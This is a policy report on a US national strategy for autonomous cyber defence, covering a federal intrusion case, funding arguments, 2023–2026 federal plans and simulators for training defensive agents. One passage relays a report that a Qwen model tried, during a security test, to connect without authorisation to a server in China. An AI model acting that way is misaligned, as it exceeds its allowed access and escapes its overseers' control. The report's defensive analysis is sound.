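# A national strategy for autonomous cyber defence in the United States: research priorities, testbeds and public-private partnerships

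## What autonomous cyber defence is and why public funding is proposed

Autonomous cyber defence is the protection of computer networks by software agents that choose and carry out actions without a human ordering each one. An agent might fix a vulnerability before an attacker exploits it, detect an intruder, disconnect an infected machine, or restore a damaged system. So far, artificial intelligence has mostly been used to detect attacks, while people decide how to respond.

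AI models have become much better at finding and using flaws in software, and the US federal government has to decide which research on automated defence to fund, what test facilities to build, and how universities, companies and agencies should divide the work. In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Britain's Alan Turing Institute set out the field's research needs and found no autonomous system in operational use. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reported credible prototypes and some early deployments, but found that the strongest results still came from controlled or pilot settings.

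### One intrusion, from entry to recovery

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, includes weak procedures and controls as well as faulty code in its glossary entry *vulnerability*. *Exploit*, an explainer from the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes an exploit as code, data or a sequence of commands that takes advantage of a vulnerability, typically to give the attacker access or control. A patch is a software repair, which NIST cautions is the immediate remedy but not necessarily the best one. NIST uses "patching" to mean applying the repair to installed software, so a patch can exist for weeks while the machines that need it remain vulnerable. An intrusion, as NIST defines it, is an event in which someone gains or tries to gain access without authorisation.

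A break-in at a large federal agency in the summer of 2024 shows how these fit together. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) investigated it and published an account without naming the victim. On 30 June 2024 a critical flaw became public in GeoServer, an open-source program for publishing maps and other geographic data. Anyone who could reach a GeoServer could, without logging in, send it text that it would run as code. The victim had two GeoServers facing the internet. Intruders found the flaw with a scanning tool and entered the first server on 11 July. They installed small programs that would let them back in, then moved on to a web server. By 14 July they were running Stowaway there, a freely available tool that relays traffic between an outside computer and the inside of a network.

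On 15 July the agency's endpoint detection software, which watches individual machines for suspicious activity, flagged Stowaway on the first GeoServer. Nobody noticed the alert. The same day CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, which gave federal agencies a deadline for fixing it. The deadline had not passed on 24 July, when the intruders entered the second GeoServer through the same flaw. They also scanned the internal network, guessed at passwords by brute force and reached a database server. On 31 July the detection software flagged a suspicious file there, and this time staff responded. On 1 August they used the same software to contain the intrusion, then brought in CISA to look for anything the intruders had left behind.

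That investigation started slowly because the agency's response plan had no procedure for outside help, the agency could not give CISA remote access to its central log system, and a change-control board had to approve CISA's monitoring software before anyone could install it. After containment, the agency must restore the affected systems and the work that depends on them, a stage called recovery. According to NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), recovery now commonly takes weeks or months, but it usually took a day or two when the previous edition appeared.

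An agent could have acted at several points. It would have had eleven days for hardening, which means removing weaknesses before an attack. With a list of the agency's servers, it could have matched the flaw to the two GeoServers and patched them, or taken them offline until staff had tested the patch. To detect the intrusion, it only needed to read the alert of 15 July. If it had responded that day by isolating the first GeoServer, it would have acted seventeen days before staff contained the intrusion. During recovery, it could have rebuilt the servers from clean copies and searched for leftover accounts and scheduled commands.

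However, an agent that cut off only the machine with the alert would have left the intruders inside, because by 15 July they had a relay on the web server, which had no endpoint protection. The agent would have had to follow the connections to that server, which its sensors did not cover. The change-control board would also have delayed it unless the agency had decided beforehand what the agent could do without approval.

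A person reading the alerts on 15 July might also have done as well as any machine, because these intruders took weeks. The argument for machine speed depends on faster attacks. CSET's example is HermeticWiper, a program that Russia launched on the eve of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine to make computers unusable. Engineers analysed it within hours, but the attackers were already inside the networks, and it was still disabling machines at least a month into the war.

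### Automation and autonomy

Much of computer security is already automatic. CISA's glossary, *Explore Terms*, defines a firewall as a tool that limits network traffic according to a set of rules. Automated rules can also search for an attack signature, which is a recognisable pattern, and trigger a response. In this kind of automation, someone has specified in advance what the software will do in each situation. A rule to disconnect any server on which Stowaway appears would have isolated the first GeoServer in July 2024. But the same rule would disconnect a server that thousands of people depended on, however bad the timing, and it would not have searched for the web server.

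CSET's working definition of autonomous cyber defence covers systems that defend an organisation "without direct human tasking" and devise their own courses of action from what they observe. The individual actions may all be familiar, such as blocking a connection, isolating a file, installing an update or returning a machine to an earlier state, but the agent selects and orders them in a situation that nobody described beforehand. CSET limits the term to action inside the defender's own network, which excludes striking back at an attacker's computers. It also distinguishes autonomy for detection from autonomy for action, and observes that researchers have largely neglected the latter.

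Between a fixed rule and a free hand there are degrees. CSET suggests a scale like the one for self-driving cars, on which the level for any action could depend on the complexity of the action and the damage a mistake would do. Applied to the GeoServer case, such a scale might look like this:

| Degree | Division of labour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The agent recommends; staff decide and act | The agent puts the Stowaway alert at the top of the queue and proposes isolating the server |
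| Action on approval | The agent prepares the step and waits for a person | The agent readies a clean copy of the database server and asks permission to wipe the old one |
| Supervised action | The agent acts at once; a person can stop or reverse it | The agent disconnects the first GeoServer and notifies the duty officer |
| Action within set bounds | The agent acts without prior approval, inside limits; people audit it afterwards | The agent patches both GeoServers overnight and blocks the relay's connections |

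An organisation could choose different rows for different actions. For example, it could let an agent block connections freely but require human approval before the agent wipes a user's computer, which CSET lists as an example of a risky step. Human defenders rarely have full freedom either. NIST notes that an organisation's leaders may keep for themselves the decision to shut down or rebuild a critical service.

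An agent that waits for approval at every step loses its speed advantage. But one that does not wait can do harm by overreacting to an attack that is not happening, and a creative attacker may deceive it in ways that would not fool a human. CSET adds that it could then be hard to determine who was at fault. Most of the people CSET consulted regarded partial autonomy as a necessary stage before fuller autonomy.

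### The economic case for public money

Public funding needs a separate justification, because banks and software companies routinely buy security products and a good defensive agent should find buyers. The argument for public money rests on four premises, which do not all support the same kind of spending.

Security benefits people who do not pay for it. Attacks on one system can spread to others, and CSET points out that a stoppage at a pipeline, a power grid or a shipping company can affect thousands or millions of people. A company deciding how much to spend on defence counts its own losses but leaves out most of theirs, so it will tend to spend less than the public would want. Some people therefore call cyber defence a public good, though it only partly fits the economist's strict definition of a good that no seller can withhold and that one person's use does not diminish. A vendor can,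 for example, withhold an agent from a water company that does not pay. Published research, free tools and repairs to shared software come much closer to the definition. The spillover argument for public funding is strongest for work whose results anyone can use, and weak for products that a vendor would have developed anyway.

Open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change, is the clearest case. Companies and agencies build on it at no charge, while many of its maintainers are volunteers who are not paid for security work. In 2024, attackers broke into a federal agency through a flaw in one open-source program. CSIS expects better security to spread slowly here without federal incentives, because money, urgency and expertise are often lacking. It asks for continuing funds from government and companies, perhaps through a non-profit body that would respect the projects'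 independence. This supports funding repairs at least as much as research, because an agent that reports flaws faster than volunteers can fix them only adds to their work.

Researchers building a realistic practice network need data on how real networks are structured and how attackers move through them. Private companies hold much of this data, but they regard it as proprietary and owe their clients confidentiality. Governments tightly control their own records of threats and incidents. A company that publishes its data bears all the risk but shares the benefit with everyone else. Funding alone will not solve this problem. CSET's suggestions include changes to liability, privacy and antitrust rules, and controlled facilities where developers can train and test an agent without learning every detail of the network.

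A testbed is a shared research facility, often built around a cyber range, which is an isolated network that resembles a real one and lets researchers run and score attacks and defences. A testbed is expensive for one team to build because it needs computing hardware, software to manage the simulated machines, and scarce staff who understand both security and large computing systems. Teams usually share such facilities because much of the cost is the same whether one team uses the range or twenty. CSET proposes subsidised access and assured funding for at least five to ten years, because the research teams are small and may not last.

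CSET also recommends prizes, citing the driverless-car races run by DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency. No vehicle finished the 2004 race in the Mojave Desert, but five finished in 2005. CSET credits the competition with helping to spur the technology. That is plausible, although some of the improvement may have come from work already under way.

One objection to public funding is that companies already invest heavily, so public money may simply replace theirs. CSIS concedes that large technology companies have the motive and the means to upgrade their own defences and those of their users, and that the private sector has developed many of the tools defenders need. Small firms that move their data to a big cloud provider can expect the same standard of protection as large corporations, although their connection to the provider may remain a weak point.

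But a town water utility is an unattractive customer for vendors. It may run old industrial control systems that need bespoke work, and it often has little money or technical expertise. A small hospital with ageing equipment is in a similar position. Serving them costs a vendor a lot and brings in little revenue, while residents and patients bear most of the harm from a successful attack. CSIS concludes that raising standards among utilities will probably take a combination of expertise, funding and pressure.

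The reply is sound, but it most directly justifies help with buying and running defences, which a grant to the waterworks could provide without any new research. The case for research money rests more on shared ranges, closed data and openly released results, which companies have little reason to supply to their competitors. Both arguments apply to organisations with no security staff, which have the most to gain from an agent that needs little supervision but are the least able to notice when it goes wrong. Somebody has to test agents for that setting, and these organisations cannot pay for the tests.

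### The federal bodies involved

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies protect their networks and respond to intrusions, and handles incident reports from operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence service, collects foreign communications and helps protect the government's military and classified systems, so it has experience of both attack and defence. NIST develops tests, reference data and security guidelines for federal systems outside national security. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works with AI companies on standards and testing methods for their models.

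Three other bodies matter mainly for research. DARPA funds high-risk projects with possible military uses, through contracts and prizes. The National Science Foundation gives grants for basic research, mostly to universities. The Energy Department's national laboratories have large computers and long experience with the power grid. One of these laboratories, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, has built a simulated network for training defensive agents.

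The National Cyber Director heads a White House office that advises the president and coordinates cyber policy across agencies. An executive order of June 2026 expanded the role of the Treasury, which already works with banks on their security. The Treasury now leads a clearinghouse through which government, AI companies and infrastructure operators are to coordinate how they find and fix software flaws. Under the same order, the NSA, NIST, CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser are to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. CSIS observes that no single agency is responsible for hardening systems across the whole government or the private sector.

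## Federal plans from 2023 to 2026, and who is in charge

No single agency is responsible for federal policy on autonomous cyber defence, so the policy is spread across documents that different offices wrote for different purposes. The four most important are a research plan from December 2023, with a later list of programmes; a short cyber strategy from March 2026; an executive order from June 2026; and a science and technology strategy from August 2026, with a related memorandum on research budgets. Over those three years, automation went from being a way to make security staff more productive to a technology that the White House lists as critical to national security. It is less clear how much funding there is for it and who is supposed to spend the money.

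### The research plan of 2023

The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014 requires the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates research across agencies, to update its *Federal Cybersecurity Research and Development Strategic Plan* every four years. The 2023 edition replaced one from 2019, so the next is due by the end of 2027. Officials from the National Science Foundation and NIST, both civilian agencies, chaired the working group for the 2023 edition, but the writing team also included people from the NSA, DARPA and the military research laboratories.

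Two of the plan's broad priorities bear directly on autonomous defence. One is better measurement of how secure and resilient a system is, and the other is a national infrastructure for experiments, large enough to represent real networks. Researchers need both to test defensive agents safely and tell whether they work. The plan combines AI-powered automation with cybersecurity education in a single research objective.

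The council also said that the government should fund long-term, high-risk research and work for agencies' own missions, that companies should pay for research with near-term uses and turn the results into products, and that universities should supply the underlying science.

The law also requires a public account of how agencies are carrying out the plan. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 Federal Cybersecurity R&D Strategic Plan Implementation Roadmap* (2024) is mostly a table of programmes that marks which goals each one serves. An NSA entry called "Autonomous cyber defense" is marked for deterring, detecting and responding to attacks. The Army lists Tactical Autonomous Active Cyber Defense, and the Office of Naval Research lists Autonomic Cyber Operations. DARPA's entry, Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments, is marked only for response, which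 CSET had called the neglected side of the field.

All four belong to the Defense Department. The nearest Homeland Security entry is a programme called Cyber Machine Learning, and CISA does not appear in the table. Civilian agencies may still be doing relevant work under broader titles. The National Science Foundation's main security programme, for example, has one line in the table but covers more than 1,000 active grants. But the only agencies that had put "autonomous" in the name of a cyber defence programme were military or intelligence agencies.

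The table gives no funding amounts, and the National Science and Technology Council cautions that the programmes vary substantially in size and that the list is not exhaustive. A member of Congress could use the table to identify the offices involved, but not to judge whether autonomous defence is a large federal effort or a handful of small contracts.

### The cyber strategy of March 2026

The White House released *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* on 6 March 2026. It covers six policy areas in about five pages. In one sentence, the administration promises to quickly adopt and promote agentic AI "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption." Agentic AI systems plan and carry out a series of actions themselves, so the promise includes autonomous cyber defence.

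It also includes disruption, which takes place on the attacker's machines and so falls outside CSET's definition of autonomous cyber defence. Elsewhere in the strategy, the White House proposes incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. An agent that blocks connections at a hospital and an agent that disables a criminal's server abroad need different tests and different legal authority. A budget for "agentic AI" could be spent entirely on the second kind and leave hospitals no safer.

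Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reads the sentence as evidence of a large shift in American policy, from AI as a security tool to autonomous agents as instruments of both defence and offence. That may be right about the direction, but one sentence is weak evidence for it. The practitioners' newsletter Resilient Cyber objects that the strategy does not specifically address agentic AI. The strategy does not specify which actions an agent may take without approval, who should test the agent beforehand, or which networks should get it first. Its related promises of AI-powered tools for federal networks, and of others to "detect, divert, and deceive" attackers, are just as general.

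Other critics focused on resources. Two days after the strategy was published, the analyst Fattahi (2026), in *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, pointed to the tension between its expansive aims and the deep cuts at CISA, one of the agencies that would have to carry out the strategy. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, written for university technology staff, says the administration had offered no detailed plan for how CISA would meet its responsibilities with limited capacity.

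Officials described the strategy as intentionally high-level and said that more detailed guidance would follow, according to Digital Watch's *The US releases national cyber strategy, prioritising offense and AI*. The White House text leaves resources to "follow-on policy vehicles", which is consistent with that description. A short statement of direction also has some value. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* welcomes the commitment that citizens and businesses will not face sophisticated attackers alone, and contrasts it with governments that have largely left defence to the victims.

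The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, finds that each of the six policy areas mirrors earlier government policy and would involve many agencies. So the criticism about resources fairly describes the document, but it could not be applied to the policy until the follow-on documents appeared.

### Executive Order 14409

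Three months later, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order includes deadlines, and Section 2 sets six tasks, each led by a different body.

Sections 2(a) and 2(b) cover military and intelligence systems. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for networks that handle intelligence, military command and classified information, had 30 days to "prioritize" the cyber defence of those networks. The Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, had the same 30 days to do so for his department's own systems. Both must take "appropriate and expeditious action", which the order does not describe further, so anything from issuing a memorandum about passwords to buying an autonomous agent would satisfy the wording.

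Section 2(c) is more specific and covers the civilian side. It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to issue guidance and Binding Operational Directives, which are compulsory instructions to civilian federal agencies. The guidance and directives are meant to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, create or expand federal programmes and services that improve AI-enabled defensive tools, and help others obtain such tools.

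The others include state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, the help can include access to covered frontier models, whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by a classified test. This part of federal policy comes closest to reaching town waterworks, which vendors have little reason to serve. But CISA can compel only federal agencies in this way. For a utility, "facilitate access" could mean anything from a free service with staff to run it to a web page listing products, depending mostly on funding.

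Section 2(d) assigns the clearinghouse for software flaws to the Treasury, and section 3 sets up the classified test. Only section 2(e) covers research grants. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, 30 days to determine whether any federal grant programmes had money available for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection".

This is a search for existing money, which is quicker than asking Congress for more. But any grant redirected to AI takes money from whatever the programme would otherwise have funded, and the programme's legal purpose may not allow it. The search also covers only vulnerability detection, which means finding flaws. It leaves out repairing them, where open-source projects most need help, and agents that detect an intruder, isolate a machine or rebuild a server.

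Section 2(f) gave the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, 60 days to expand the hiring and placement of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme for technologists. Agencies that run autonomous agents need people who can set the agents' limits and read their logs. However, the section sets no hiring target, and the government has to compete with AI companies on pay.

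Agencies are to implement the order "subject to the availability of appropriations", a common clause in executive orders. A president can tell agencies what to do first with the money they have, but only Congress can give them more. Another standard clause prevents anyone from suing an agency for missing a deadline.

The National Cyber Director's office exists to coordinate this kind of work, but he leads none of the six tasks in section 2. Other officials must consult him or coordinate with him on three of them, and he also takes part in section 3, so he can follow most of the effort but does not control any part of it.

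### Research priorities and research budgets

The order covers what agencies should do within weeks. That summer, the administration issued two documents on what scientists should work on over the following years, and they treat cyber defence quite differently.

The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, lists critical and emerging technologies in fourteen areas in an appendix. The information management and cybersecurity area includes "AI-enabled and autonomous cyber capabilities" and the security of industrial control systems. The AI area includes autonomous systems for the cyber domain, protection of AI systems against deception, and ways to identify and authenticate autonomous agents. Authenticating a defensive agent is a practical problem because the network has to distinguish it from an intruder who imitates it.

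The White House tells relevant agencies to focus part of their research specifically on keeping American leadership in the areas on this list. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office, and the National Security Council are to coordinate more detailed strategies or plans for the individual technologies. Autonomous cyber defence could get its own national research plan or a paragraph in a plan for cybersecurity as a whole, but the strategy sets no date for either.

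The strategy also sets out how agencies should divide costs with industry. They should seek partnerships with companies in the early and middle stages of development, and usually rely more on the private sector in later stages, including by buying from it. They should take on more of the burden where a security need is critical and companies have little incentive to invest. This last principle resembles the economic argument for public research on defence, and it would favour shared ranges and open data over another commercial detection product.

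Agencies base their budget requests on a different document. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), a memorandum of 21 July, sets their research priorities for fiscal year 2028. Michael Kratsios heads OSTP and Russell Vought heads OMB, the two offices that review the requests. The memorandum's national missions are AI for science, quantum computing, fusion, space, robotics and semiconductors, and do not include cyber defence. The nearest items are cryptography and the mathematics behind secure information systems, which are worth funding but would not train or test a defensive agent.

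The memorandum's argument about AI is one possible reason. Kratsios and Vought want to keep federal money out of fields where private capital is already abundant, and they note that industry's share of national research funding has doubled over half a century. Computer security has plenty of private capital, so a research team that wanted federal money for autonomous defence would have to show that companies will not do its part of the work.

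The funding methods suit autonomous cyber defence better than the subjects do. Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to propose steady operating support for shared facilities, open testbeds to universities and companies, and consider highly secure data centres for sensitive research. They also want more grants of five years or longer, with all the money set aside in the first year, in line with CSET's recommendation of five to ten years of assured funding. They want small "fast grants" decided in under a month, and prizes that attract at least three private dollars for each federal dollar. An agency could use these methods to fund a cyber range if it included one in its request.

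Timing is difficult because fiscal year 2028 doesn't begin until October 2027, sixteen months after the executive order. CSIS argues that every organisation using business software should harden its defences within a few months, because frontier models are improving so fast. No research budget works that quickly, so a national strategy needs an emergency programme that uses existing tools, as well as research for later years. The memorandum does set one earlier deadline, under which agencies with research budgets of at least $3 billion had to send the White House action plans within 90 days, by 19 October 2026. But those plans cover practices such as grant length and researcher training, while research subjects are still chosen in the budget requests.

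Money, deadlines, responsibility and measures of success compare as follows:

| Document | Money for autonomous defence | Deadlines | Who is responsible | Measures of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council plan and its 2025 roadmap | Roadmap lists programmes without amounts | New plan every four years, by law | Each agency for its own programmes | None in the roadmap; better metrics are a research goal |
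| White House cyber strategy, March 2026 | Left to later documents | None | No agency named | Left to later documents |
| White House order, June 2026 | A search for unspent grant money | 30 or 60 days for each task | A named lead for each task | None |
| Kratsios and Vought memorandum, July 2026 | Not among the priorities | 90 days, for plans on research practices | Heads of agencies | None for cyber defence |
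| White House science strategy, August 2026 | No sums | None | OSTP and the National Security Council coordinate later plans | None |

Of the five documents, only the June order gives every task a date and a named lead, and research is the smallest part of it. None of the five makes clear how the government would recognise success. Measures could include the number of utilities with a working defensive agent, the days between a flaw's publication and its repair on federal machines, or how often an agent raises false alarms on a shared test network.

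### The task force and the senators' letters

On 4 October 2026 Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's new official term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the force will coordinate the administration's AI strategy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

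The task force must recommend responses to threats that include AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. But its leaders' first public remarks were mainly about the conduct of AI companies. Clayton told an interviewer that a central priority was how companies report incidents. He gave the example of 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department during testing. Vice chairman Scott Kupor, who also runs the Office of Personnel Management, spoke of outside security audits and ways for the government to check companies' safety claims, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

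Incident reports would help defenders by showing how autonomous agents get into systems. But holding the makers of an attacking agent responsible is separate from equipping its targets to defend themselves. Foreign intelligence services and criminals with their own models will not file reports with the task force.

Two senators have pressed Clayton to take on the second job. Maria Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. In October they wrote to Clayton and Kratsios to ask for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and the growing threat of AI-enabled attacks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) describes this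 as a request for a comprehensive national strategy on both.

Their second letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published with the date of 17 November, goes to Clayton alone and is about defence. It opens with four incidents, which are not equally strong evidence:

- AI had found serious flaws, decades old, in PHP, a programming language behind millions of websites. Governments and companies took sites offline to patch them.
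- Large American banks had found AI agents in customers' accounts, and in some cases could not tell whether the customer had sent the agent.
- A series of attacks on Japanese companies and financial institutions had led to large leaks of data.
- The AI company Cohere reported that a Chinese-made Qwen model had tried, during a security test, to connect to a server in China without authorisation.

The PHP case best supports the senators' argument because discovery was fast and repair was disruptive, and the main complaint in their letter is that installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months. The problem at the banks concerns identity, which better patching would not fix. The senators mention threats to Japan "bolstered by the power of AI" but do not explain what AI contributed. They also concede that the finding about the Qwen model does not establish deliberate malice.

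Several large computer failures happened in the same days, including one that halted US air travel. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* notes that the senior homeland security official attributed them to ageing systems. The failures support the case for modernisation but are little evidence about AI.

The senators ask the task force to bring together AI developers, including open-source ones, with security companies, infrastructure operators, the national laboratories, NIST, CISA and other federal agencies. The first aim is to secure existing systems with AI tools that continuously look for flaws, develop and test fixes, and block attacks before they spread. Because permanent fixes take time, the Senate Commerce Committee letter also calls for ways to protect exposed systems immediately. NIST would work with academic and independent experts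 to write guidance, evaluation methods and standards for defensive AI tools, and CISA would speed up the tools' adoption by banks, hospitals, utilities and small businesses. The senators also want strong security standards for autonomous AI agents, which would apply to defensive agents too.

This is more precise about roles than the March strategy. It is also the latest of several similar requests from members of Congress to different people. On 13 May 2026, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), House members asked the National Cyber Director to convene government and industry. They wanted wider access to the new models for trusted defenders and a plan for handling large numbers of flaws found by AI. In a letter published by Senate Democrats, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked the Department of Homeland Security for a plan by 1 July to coordinate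 the response to AI-enabled hacking.

The June order then gave the Treasury the job of coordinating work on security flaws, and by the autumn legislators were addressing their letters to the Director of National Intelligence. Each choice of addressee was reasonable at the time, but together the choices suggest that experienced legislators did not know which office was in charge, or did not believe it could do the work.

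### An intelligence lead or a civilian one

The argument for putting the intelligence and defence agencies in charge rests first on their expertise. The NSA studies foreign attackers and conducts its own operations, so it knows which weaknesses a capable opponent would use. The autonomous programmes on the 2025 list are military, and under the June order the director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models. Much of the evidence about attackers is classified, and an agency that already holds it can use it to design tests without negotiating for access. Unlike most coordinators, Clayton also has both a mandate from the president and a reporting deadline.

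However, most of the networks that need defending are civilian. A rural hospital needs a tool that works with old equipment and somebody to call when the tool disconnects the wrong machine, and an intelligence service is not set up to provide either. Secrecy also hinders research, because university researchers cannot build on experiments they are not allowed to read about. In its science strategy, the White House tells agencies to avoid and roll back classification that needlessly keeps researchers out.

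Software makers may also hesitate to report an unrepaired flaw to a service that breaks into foreign systems, because such a service sometimes has a use for the flaw. The government can reduce that worry with rules on disclosure, but it cannot remove it while the same organisation both receives the reports and breaks into foreign systems.

A civilian lead would have the opposite strengths. CISA already issues binding directives to civilian agencies and works with infrastructure operators, and NIST already writes standards that companies use. The weakness of a civilian lead would be capacity. Schumer pointed out in the letter published by Senate Democrats that CISA had had no Senate-confirmed director during Trump's second term, and that the president had not yet named a candidate. Whatever its legal powers, an agency that has lost staff and lacks a permanent head is poorly placed to get the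 NSA, the Treasury and the large AI companies to agree. The BRIDGE AI Act, one of the House bills of November 2026, would address the shortage of expertise through a staff exchange with laboratories and universities.

The defence side is also short of capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations says that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, has struggled to staff its existing missions. Supporting operations in Iran and elsewhere may leave it less able to defend infrastructure at home. The command also went nearly a year without a confirmed leader.

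Both sides are short of people, so capacity does not determine who should lead. Congress and the president could fix CISA's weakness with appropriations and a nomination. But secrecy and the conflict between fixing software flaws and exploiting them are part of an intelligence agency's work, and more money would not remove them. This favours a civilian lead for open research, shared testbeds and help for small operators, with the NSA responsible for the classified tests that only it can run.

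The senators' November proposal is close to this arrangement. The intelligence director would act as convenor, NIST would set the standards and CISA would get the tools into use. The proposal still needs someone to take over from the convenor, because the task force reports around 1 February 2027 and a cyber range needs an owner and a budget for at least five years. That owner could be named in the research council's next four-year plan, which Congress requires by December 2027.

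## Defensive agents trained in simulated networks

An agent that learns by trial and error cannot practise on a working network, because its errors would cut off real users. Most research on autonomous defence has therefore used simulated networks, which researchers can reset after every mistake. Agents have learned to defend small simulated networks, but they often do worse on real ones. Researchers call this drop in performance the sim-to-real gap, and its causes largely determine what a national testbed should contain.

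### The roadmap of 2023

CSET and the Alan Turing Institute published their joint roadmap, *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, in June 2023. In it, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) drew on 23 interviews, two literature reviews and their own experiments with published agents.

Researchers concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The method had already produced programs that beat expert humans at Go and the video game Dota 2. Security researchers took it up late, and in 2020 an undergraduate's thesis project was still one of the most advanced tools online for applying it to their field. By 2023, defence and intelligence research bodies in the United States, Australia, Britain and Canada had all released training simulators or published descriptions of them.

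The first barrier was the number of possible actions. Ten computers, each running ten programs with ten possible security settings, already give an agent a thousand, about three times the number of opening moves in Go. Unlike a Go player, who sees the whole board, the agent faces an intruder who hides and may plant false evidence. Another barrier was that designers fixed the number of an agent's inputs and outputs before training, so it was unclear how to add a computer to the network or give the agent a new action.

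The people interviewed wanted agents that adapt to new threats, record the reasons for their decisions and show staff what is happening. Staff should also be able to redirect an agent or shut it down. The agent should resist theft and tampering, and work on networks that differ from the one it trained on.

Besides the shared ranges, data and prizes, Lohn and colleagues asked for research on where autonomy helps defenders more than attackers, and on whether a good defending agent can be trained without also building a good attacking one. They also wanted thresholds for how trustworthy an agent must be before it may take a given action. CSET's one-page *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense* calls the barriers "surmountable". The full roadmap is more cautious, offering no guarantee of success and putting the goal years into the future.

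### How an agent learns to defend a network

The state of a network is everything that is true of it at one moment, such as which programs are running, who is logged in and where the intruders are. No defender sees all of this, so the agent receives an observation, usually a list of numbers drawn from logs and alerts. In the GeoServer break-in, the state on 15 July 2024 included a relay on the web server, but the defenders observed only an alert on another machine.

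The agent then chooses an action, such as scanning a machine, isolating it or restoring it from a clean copy. The network changes in response to this action and to what the attacker and ordinary users do. The agent gets a new observation and a reward, which is a numerical score for the result. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical scheme: minus 2 when a machine is compromised, minus 1 for restoring a machine, and plus 0.1 for taking no action.

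A run of such steps, from a starting point to a stopping point, is an episode. The agent's aim is to maximise the total reward over the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ at the second, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that ten steps remain, γ is 0.9 and one machine is compromised. If the agent does nothing, it scores minus 1.9 at every step, for a total of about minus 12.4. If it restores the machine in the first step and the intruder stays away, it scores minus 1 at that step and 0.1 at each later step, for a total of about minus 0.45. Over many episodes, the training software adjusts the agent so that it usually restores the machine. The agent's rule for turning observations into actions is called its policy.

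The mathematics assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so anything the agent needs to remember must be in its observation or in a memory that the designers add. Lohn and colleagues cite attacking agents studied by Microsoft that found a password in one step and had no way to remember it in the next. A defender with the same weakness would forget which machines an intruder had already visited.

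The defensive agent also needs an opponent. In most simulators this is an attacking agent that follows a fixed strategy, and some add agents that imitate ordinary users. If the attacker always enters by the same route, the defender learns to watch that route. If there are no simulated users, it never learns that isolating a machine interrupts someone's work.

### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

The best-known simulator is CybORG, which Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group released in 2021. It is free to use and was designed with defence in mind. It became the simulator for the CAGE challenges, a series of competitions in which teams submit defending agents.

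Researchers have used the second challenge most. Its network had thirteen computers, and the defender could monitor them, clean them or set up decoys, which made 158 possible actions. The winning agent considered only 36 of these actions. Its neural networks had 20,938 adjustable numbers in total. The Go program AlphaGo had 8.2 million, and an agent that balances a pole on a cart, a standard beginner's exercise, had about 450. Lohn and colleagues judged the state of the art to be closer to the pole-balancing agent than to AlphaGo.

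The winner also had a separate set of networks for each of the two scripted attackers it might face. That was sensible in a competition, but hospitals don't know their attackers that well.

Even less realistically, the defender in this version of CybORG sees everything the attacker does by default, as Oesch, Austria and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory point out in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024). They changed the simulator to reveal each action only with some probability. They estimated realistic probabilities of 50% for the creation of a new user account, 15% for a new process and 5% for a new session. The agent's performance depended on these probabilities, so an agent trained with full visibility may fail on a network where most of an intruder's steps go unseen.

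Oesch and colleagues also replaced the simulator's raw data with alerts like those from existing security products. An agent trained on alerts did better than one trained on the raw data when the detector made no errors. This supports using alerts, which would also make agents easier to connect to the tools organisations already own, but the test left out the hardest part of the problem, which is handling detector errors.

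Other researchers have since repaired faults in the simulator and published a lighter version. The fourth CAGE challenge, described in 2025, switched to several defending agents that work together. Lohn and colleagues, like the Oak Ridge team, had suggested this kind of design, with the work divided among specialised agents that each have fewer actions.

### The cost of a false alarm

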